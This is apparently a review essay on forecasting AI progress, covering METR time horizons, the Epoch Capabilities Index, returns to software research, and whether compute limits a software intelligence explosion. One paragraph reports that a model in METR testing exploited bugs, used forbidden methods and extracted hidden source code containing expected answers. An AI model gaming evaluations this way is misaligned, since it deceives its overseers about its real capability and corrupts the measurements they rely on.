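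*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the temporary speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A company can expand this training very quickly while it uses little computing power, but not once it uses a large share of the company's total.

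By spring 2026 METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models well. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. Only 31 of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and it had timed humans on just five of those. The times for the rest were estimates.

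Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about a year of progress at recent rates, so a single model in this range cannot show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

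Cheating made measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is roughly tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared. The doubling time was much shorter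 than in the original study. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, between January's estimates of 89 and 131 days, so there is no clear sign that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026, as it would on a super-exponential path.

In the update, models did less well on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Research taste depends on this kind of judgment, so a time horizon of a working week on software tasks could greatly overstate how much AI research the models can do alone.

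### How far errors in the human times matter

METR's formula treats the human time for each task as exact, although it is often an average of a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%.

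The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined another assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the shape of this relationship from data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

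Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement comes from GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

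They also calculated a direct ability score for each AI, which, like Elo, measures the logarithm of the odds of success. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so its straight line represents both a linear rise in ability and exponential growth in horizon length.

The flat stretch is a reason for caution about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay steady beyond the roughly 30-hour limit of the tasks they studied. If month-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than week-long ones, the horizon will rise sharply without any sudden gain in ability. If they are much harder, the horizon's growth will slow while ability keeps rising at the same rate.

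### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Some researchers expect horizons to grow super-exponentially. The usual reason, which Todd gives, is that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks lasting several weeks should also manage tasks lasting several months. One reader replied that a junior software developer who can complete a multi-week feature can't necessarily guide a huge project over several years as well as a senior developer can. The reply is persuasive if long tasks call for new skills, such as design judgment, but less so if they mostly require the same skills for longer.

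The horizon could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, it completes 93.3% of one-hour tasks. That rises to 99.3% with a 100-hour horizon and 99.93% with a 1,000-hour horizon. If the AI stops making fatal mistakes, its success rate reaches 100% and its horizon becomes infinite. The two measures are not "similar" in the technical sense, because only the success rate has a maximum.

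An AI could have an infinite 50% horizon without being perfect. If it completed 60% of tasks regardless of their length, its success rate would never fall to 50%.

An AI with an infinite time horizon could still be below human level in important ways, since METR's tasks do not test creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. It could also be much worse than some later system at harder problems of the same kind. It might not speed up research either, because a time horizon measures how long the tasks are, not how fast the AI completes them.

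### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a broader range of work than METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes it as a single scale that combines many benchmarks, and Todd counted 37 in spring 2026. Combining them is useful because each benchmark can distinguish between models over only part of the range of ability, since weak models all fail the hard benchmarks and strong models all get nearly full marks on the easy ones.

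The ECI uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people or models answering them at the same time. One common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, e^a, so the scale is logarithmic, like Elo. A straight line on the ECI can therefore represent exponential improvement in the odds of success. Unlike an hour of human work, a point on the ECI has no everyday meaning.

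Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write working machine-learning code

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which meant steady progress. Another used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. A third allowed a single bend at any date. The other five accelerated continuously, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. For the METR measure, Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth of the horizon and an exponential curve means double-exponential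 growth.

A curve with more free parameters can nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. It then checked whether leaving out individual results changed the curves' ranking.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across them, separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models predicted best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. If that fit is right, progress moved from one steady rate to a higher one, which in the growth equation is closer to a larger k than to a growth exponent above 1. However, several continuously accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, and Epoch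 could not determine a precise growth rate. The test is not good evidence that progress will keep speeding up.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts in that test and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected.

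The other three measures are mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Developers have concentrated on these fields. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. That would fit the poor results on METR's judgment tasks in November.

A single impressive model adds little to this kind of evidence. Mythos Preview looked roughly on trend in outside estimates of its ECI score but ahead of trend on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with rivals, and an unusually large training run, none of which would make later models improve faster.

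### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons. Naam then compared these with OpenAI's and Google's published estimates of the task length at which the AI used inside their companies succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 114 times as long as Google's.

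The gap was even larger for the best models available on 1 September. The converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. By these figures, AI could reliably complete internal tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect. Benchmark designers favour clear tasks that a computer can score, whereas real work is messier. METR found the same tendency in its tests, where agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

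A 33-fold gap in task length can come from a much smaller gap in reliability. If success falls with task length as gradually as Todd's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, the AI completes about 39% of tasks at a length where the benchmark predicts 80%, which is still a serious shortfall.

The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it stays constant. If real-world horizons stayed 33 times shorter than METR's and both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. Naam says the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast. If this continues, the benchmark trend overstates both how useful AI already is for research and how quickly it is becoming more useful. But four months is a short time, and the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in reliability.

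Naam lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Todd's best guess is that progress in mathematics drives much of the ECI at its upper end, so the conversion could overstate how well models handle long software tasks. Part of the gap would then come from an error in the conversion rather than a difference between benchmarks and real work.

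Another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead, cannot explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with the horizons predicted for those same models. Naam's comparison uses little, if any, data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, so its internal horizon could well be longer and growing faster.

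The third objection is that some tasks are impossible, which could account for much more of the gap. If one in six of the tasks that staff give to AI were impossible, the AI would have to succeed on 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming the same gradual fall in reliability as before, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon about 30-fold. METR's tasks include far fewer impossible ones because METR removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring.

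A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, so it would not explain why the gap is growing. But the share may not be constant, because staff may give harder and vaguer work to better models. That would hold down the internal horizon even while the models improved. To tell these explanations apart, the companies would have to give successive models the same set of real tasks and record how many a human expert could complete.

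## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Better AI can do more research, which improves AI further. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. With computing power and human staff fixed, AI progress speeds up only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the extra difficulty of the next one requires.

Bostrom combined the two effects in a ratio, in which an AI's speed of improvement equals the skilled design effort applied to it ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued over the likely result. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's idea of recursion, in which people give an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Yudkowsky expected such an AI either to stall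 or to improve explosively, because steady growth would need almost exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, so that no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky was right that exponential growth requires a precise balance, but growth can look steady for many doublings if its exponent is slightly above or below 1.

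### The Jones model

Jones's 1995 growth model, in which new ideas get harder to find, turns the argument into an equation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·E^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The left side is the percentage growth rate of software efficiency.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve, and at β = 0.5, each doubling cuts that rate by 29%.

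When humans do all the research, steady growth requires an ever larger effort. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5, effort must double twice for each doubling of software efficiency.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is c·A, where c is the computing power available to run it, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With c fixed, putting c·A in place of E gives

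dA/dt = θ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which is also when r is above 1. The two numbers cross 1 together, but they are different quantities. They are related by

p − 1 = β·(r − 1)

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When software efficiency doubles, the extra AI labour makes research 1.62 times as fast (2^0.7), while ideas become 1.41 times as hard to find (2^0.5). Efficiency's percentage growth rate therefore rises by 15%, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 1 instead, ideas become twice as hard to find, the growth rate falls by a fifth, and the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

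The value of r shows whether progress accelerates but not how strongly. If r is 1.5, p is 1.1 when β is 0.2 and 1.5 when β is 1. In the earlier worked example, with a first doubling of six months and ten doublings to go, takeoff would last 45 months with the lower β and 20 months with the higher one.

Confusing the two meanings of r can therefore make mild acceleration look strong. In the same example, if r is the growth exponent, a value of 1.2 gives a takeoff of 35 months. If r is the returns to research and β is 0.25, the same value gives a growth exponent of only 1.05 and a takeoff of 52 months.

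### Epoch's estimates

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds. Epoch converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them, which gave a detailed record of software efficiency. It measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

The central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. If AI research works like chess programming, a loop that depends on software alone would probably slow down, but the data do not rule out acceleration.

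Epoch also studied computer vision, linear programming, reinforcement learning and programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of them was statistically significant. For each field, Epoch had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years, and compared it with the number of authors publishing on the subject. Epoch gives more weight to its Stockfish result because the Stockfish data are much better.

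Returns in the wider economy look far lower. Epoch cites a published estimate of 0.32 for the United States, and its own replication gave a median of 0.25. At 0.25, research effort has to double four times to double productivity once. Software research seems unusually productive by comparison, but Epoch does not consider its results strong evidence that software alone could produce singular growth.

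### Eth and Davidson's reading

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double in different parts of AI.

| Field | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | running the system | 15 months |
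| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | training | 16 months |
| Translation | training | 4 or 6 months |
| The board game Go | training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | training | 25 days |
| Atari games | use of training data | 10–18 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | training | 8 months |
| Language models, since late 2021 | cost of running | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on the language models, because automated researchers will most likely be based on them and there is more data on them. They chose six months as a compromise between the eight-month figure, which leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the 3.6-month figure, which includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They compared software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.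 In the Jones model, this means r is above 1 and automated research would accelerate.

Their conclusion is sensitive to the doubling time, which has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for language-model training. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 2.4 with a doubling time of 5 months and 0.86 with one of 14 months.

Newer figures have not narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. It also cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of software growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives the r each combination implies.

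| Software growth per year | r if effort doubles yearly | r if it triples | r if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, average) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4-fold (Eth and Davidson's six months) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The threshold of 1 falls in the middle of the table's values for r, so someone could get a result above or below it by choosing which published growth rates to use.

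### What is wrong with the data

Researchers infer software efficiency by estimating how much AI would have improved from extra computing power alone and crediting the rest to software. Any error in the computing figures therefore becomes an error in the software figures. Companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. A count of authors in a field includes people who contributed nothing to the best systems, and a company's headcount includes salespeople and lawyers. Neither measure counts work done by AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than staff numbers, estimates of r that use staff numbers are too high.

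A single average growth rate per field also gives only the ratio of λ to β, and only if growth has been steady. It can't be used to check whether the Jones equation fits the data. Even a perfect estimate of r from such data would show only whether p is above or below 1.

Some of the efficiency figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Substituting c·A for human labour requires a measure of how efficiently AI runs, but Epoch's computer vision data measure training efficiency, and its reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs.

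The hardest problem is that research effort, computing power and software all grew together. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by computing power. Software appears to improve steadily while companies keep buying chips, but if they stop, new algorithms bring no further gains, however many researchers work on them. Past data from such a world could look much like data from one where software can improve without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the effects of labour and computing power using data from four AI companies, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

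### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, argue that new evidence will have to come from tests designed for the purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest several:

- A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress.
- It could do the same with AI agents in place of human researchers, which would be cheaper.
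- It could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
- It could give some researchers a more capable model than others and measure the difference in their output.

The random allocation would be the most informative, because it would break the link between effort and computing power that spoils the historical data. It could also measure λ directly, by showing how much a team gains from extra researchers when its computing power stays fixed. None of these tests would reveal within a few weeks how quickly ideas get harder to find (β), because researchers would have to repeat the tests as the software improved.

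Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour. Publishing these figures would take very little work and would improve estimates of research effort, but it might help competitors.

### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that AI will soon set off an intelligence explosion. Naam expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies and accepts that it already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

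The chart accompanying this claim links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists that includes Cunningham and colleagues. In their paper, they avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it to mean different things. METR (2026) notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback that makes growth super-exponential or needs no humans. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

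In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

loop strength = returns to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra AI capability from better software

Each factor is an elasticity, which compares percentage changes. Acceleration sustains itself when the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so they set the returns to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. The loop can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point.

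The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Even if AI had quadrupled research effort over those 16 points, it would have grown by only 9% per point.

On these figures the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so it is 1.8 times too weak, rather than Naam's 5–10 times. Naam's range corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows which inputs to the same method would give a strength in that range.

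| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With r at 1, the loop is 5–10 times too weak if AI has raised research effort about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold. An increase of that size is quite plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Labour is also only one input to research. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has the same weight in research, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

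Other reasonable inputs lead to the opposite conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, r is 2.1, and a fourfold gain puts the loop above the threshold. The 9% figure is also an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. If the second of the two doublings in a fourfold gain came within the last four of the 16 points, each of those four points added 19%, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration even if r is 1.

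Naam's estimate is therefore possible but looks more precise than the evidence allows. In the METR note, two of the Elasticity Institute paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Since Naam wrote, METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

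A loop several times too weak to keep doubling times constant also slows progress less than one might expect. In the Jones model, the growth exponent is p = 1 + β·(loop strength − 1). If β is 0.25, the value Davidson and Houlden chose, a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2 gives an exponent of nearly 0.8, so each doubling takes 15–17% longer than the last. At a strength of 0.56, each takes 8% longer. These figures are for the case where companies stop adding staff and computing power, which they show no sign of doing.

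### Today's loop and a fully automated one

Naam asks whether even fully automated AI research would cause a runaway explosion, but we can't tell from the strength of today's loop. At present, better AI raises research effort only through the parts of the work that AI can do. In the simple Jones model with full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort by definition, and the loop strength is r. A loop strength of 0.2 today could therefore rise above 1 later.

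AI is still far from that point on at least one test. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks, each with a working solution to improve. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between that solution and a perfect score. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Perfect scores may be unattainable on some tasks, so these percentages do not show how close the models are to human researchers. But they give little reason to assume that AI labour can already replace human labour throughout the research process.

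The loop can also weaken after a strong start. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some algorithms much faster than others. If two processes each use half of a system's computation and AI can improve only one of them, it can reduce the total by at most half. Progress may accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learns to improve the other process too. AI is likely to help most where it can check its results with little computation, as when making a model run faster, and least where a test requires a long training run, as with a new architecture. An acceleration measured during such a spurt would overstate the returns to AI research as a whole.

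### Feedback through other industries and the economy

Software is only one part of the technology behind AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors. They conclude that growth can become explosive even with diminishing returns in each sector, because automation strengthens two kinds of feedback: advances in one sector speed up research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research.

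As a made-up example, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.6% and the rate of hardware improvement by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the hardware rate by 0.6% and the software rate by 0.5%. Each sector on its own has a growth exponent of 0.6, so its progress slows down. But if both improve by 1%, each sector's rate of improvement rises by 1.1%, so the pair behaves like a single technology with a growth exponent of 1.1.

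With more sectors, the effects form a matrix showing how strongly each sector speeds up every other. The matrix's largest eigenvalue acts as the growth exponent for the whole network, and growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1. In the example, it is 1.1.

In the economic feedback loop, more capable AI raises output, and companies invest part of the extra income in chips, data and research, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this investment rises in proportion to output. A single AI company can already benefit from this loop. Leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although they still depend largely on outside investors. The effect on the whole economy is much harder to find. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

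Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, so capability would pass every finite level, including superhuman AI, before then.

The result depends heavily on how the model combines tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the usual assumption, called Cobb–Douglas, under which enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. This rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do. If such bottlenecks exist, each additional AI worker contributes less than the one before, and growth gradually slows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive despite these bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining human tasks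 fast enough. Their finding therefore depends on the speed of automation, and their six-year figure starts from the point where software research is already fully automated.

Explosive growth in the mathematical sense can be slow. World Commerce Review notes that feedback that is only just strong enough may take many decades to affect output much. At a growth exponent of 1.05, for instance, all the doublings before the singularity together take 29 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the singularity is about 15 years away, and if it takes five years, the singularity is nearly 150 years away.

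*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that singular growth is harder to achieve than models of this kind suggest, because successive rounds of improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero length. This objection is especially strong for feedback through hardware and the wider economy, since companies need time to build chip factories, data centres and power plants.

The model is therefore a more convincing reply to Naam over years than over months. Epoch had already pointed out that accelerating growth is much easier to reach if computing power increases along with software, and an r slightly below 1 in software research would not prevent it. A takeoff of a few months leaves little time for new factories or extra tax and sales revenue to matter, so it would depend almost entirely on the returns to software research, and estimates of those returns from existing data fall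 both above and below 1.

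## Whether computing power limits the speed of AI research

In a takeoff driven by software alone, a company would gain far more AI researchers but no more chips. The extra researchers might achieve less than their numbers suggest, because they usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that research needs both computing power to test ideas and researchers to come up with experiments worth running. With a fixed stock of chips, millions of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

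*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering has made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that some new methods take a huge number of operations to develop because researchers must train large models. Others, such as better ways to divide work among chips, take few operations but need many chips at once.

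Believers in a software explosion reply that AIs doing the research would waste fewer experiments. Sceptics accept this but expect the savings to run out. After that, each advance would need more experiments because ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress on fixed hardware would slow.

### The production function

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

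Y = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software research, L is research labour and C is computing power, all measured relative to today. The weight α is labour's share of the work. The substitution parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas equation, L^α·C^(1−α).

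Suppose the weights are equal and computing power stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves

maximum speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

Even with infinitely many researchers, the maximum speed is 2^5, or 32, times today's at ρ = −0.2 and twice today's at ρ = −1.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Infinite labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
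| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceilings also depend heavily on the weights. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling rises from 32 to about 410 if labour's weight is 0.7, and falls to 6 if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured ρ or the weights well for AI research.

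These are ceilings on speed, not on capability. At 32 times today's speed, a company would do a decade's research in under four months. But once extra labour no longer helps, harder ideas slow progress down. Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means in the long run, and their result translates directly into the growth exponent, p. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for duplicated work (λ = 0.6) and for how fast ideas get harder to find (β = 0.25), there are three cases:

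- If ρ is below 0, p falls towards 1 − β, or 0.75, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.
- If ρ is 0, p is 1.05, as in their own model.
- If ρ is above 0, p rises towards 1 + λ − β, or 1.35, and each doubling takes 22% less time.

With a negative ρ, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

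### The economists' objection

Epoch AI researchers used this formula to argue that a shortage of computing power would stop a software intelligence explosion. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out their argument and a long reply to it. Epoch knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that complementarity this strong would end an explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

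Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch had arrived at the tenfold figure, but a short calculation supports it. With equal weights and fixed computing power, 1% more labour raises research speed by s%, where s = L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ). The value of s starts at 0.5 and falls as labour grows. Progress accelerates only while λ·s is greater than β, which requires s to be above 0.42 with the values above. It falls below that level once labour has grown 2.3-fold at ρ = −0.4, 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2, or 29-fold at ρ = −0.1.

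Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research at 2 to 100 times its present speed. If AI research resembles the industries behind these estimates, automating it would bring a burst of faster progress, then a slowdown.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. They come from messy data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many factors of ten. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher.

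Long-run data give some reason to expect a higher value. Over decades, economies behave roughly as if ρ were 0, and Jones has suggested that firms gradually invent production methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. However, firms that reorganise over decades can also buy different machinery, whereas a company with fixed hardware can only change how it uses its existing chips. In an extreme case that Davidson calls a toy example, unlimited AIs could work through an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning, without running the experiment. But those AIs would also run on chips, and would almost certainly use far more computing power than the experiment.

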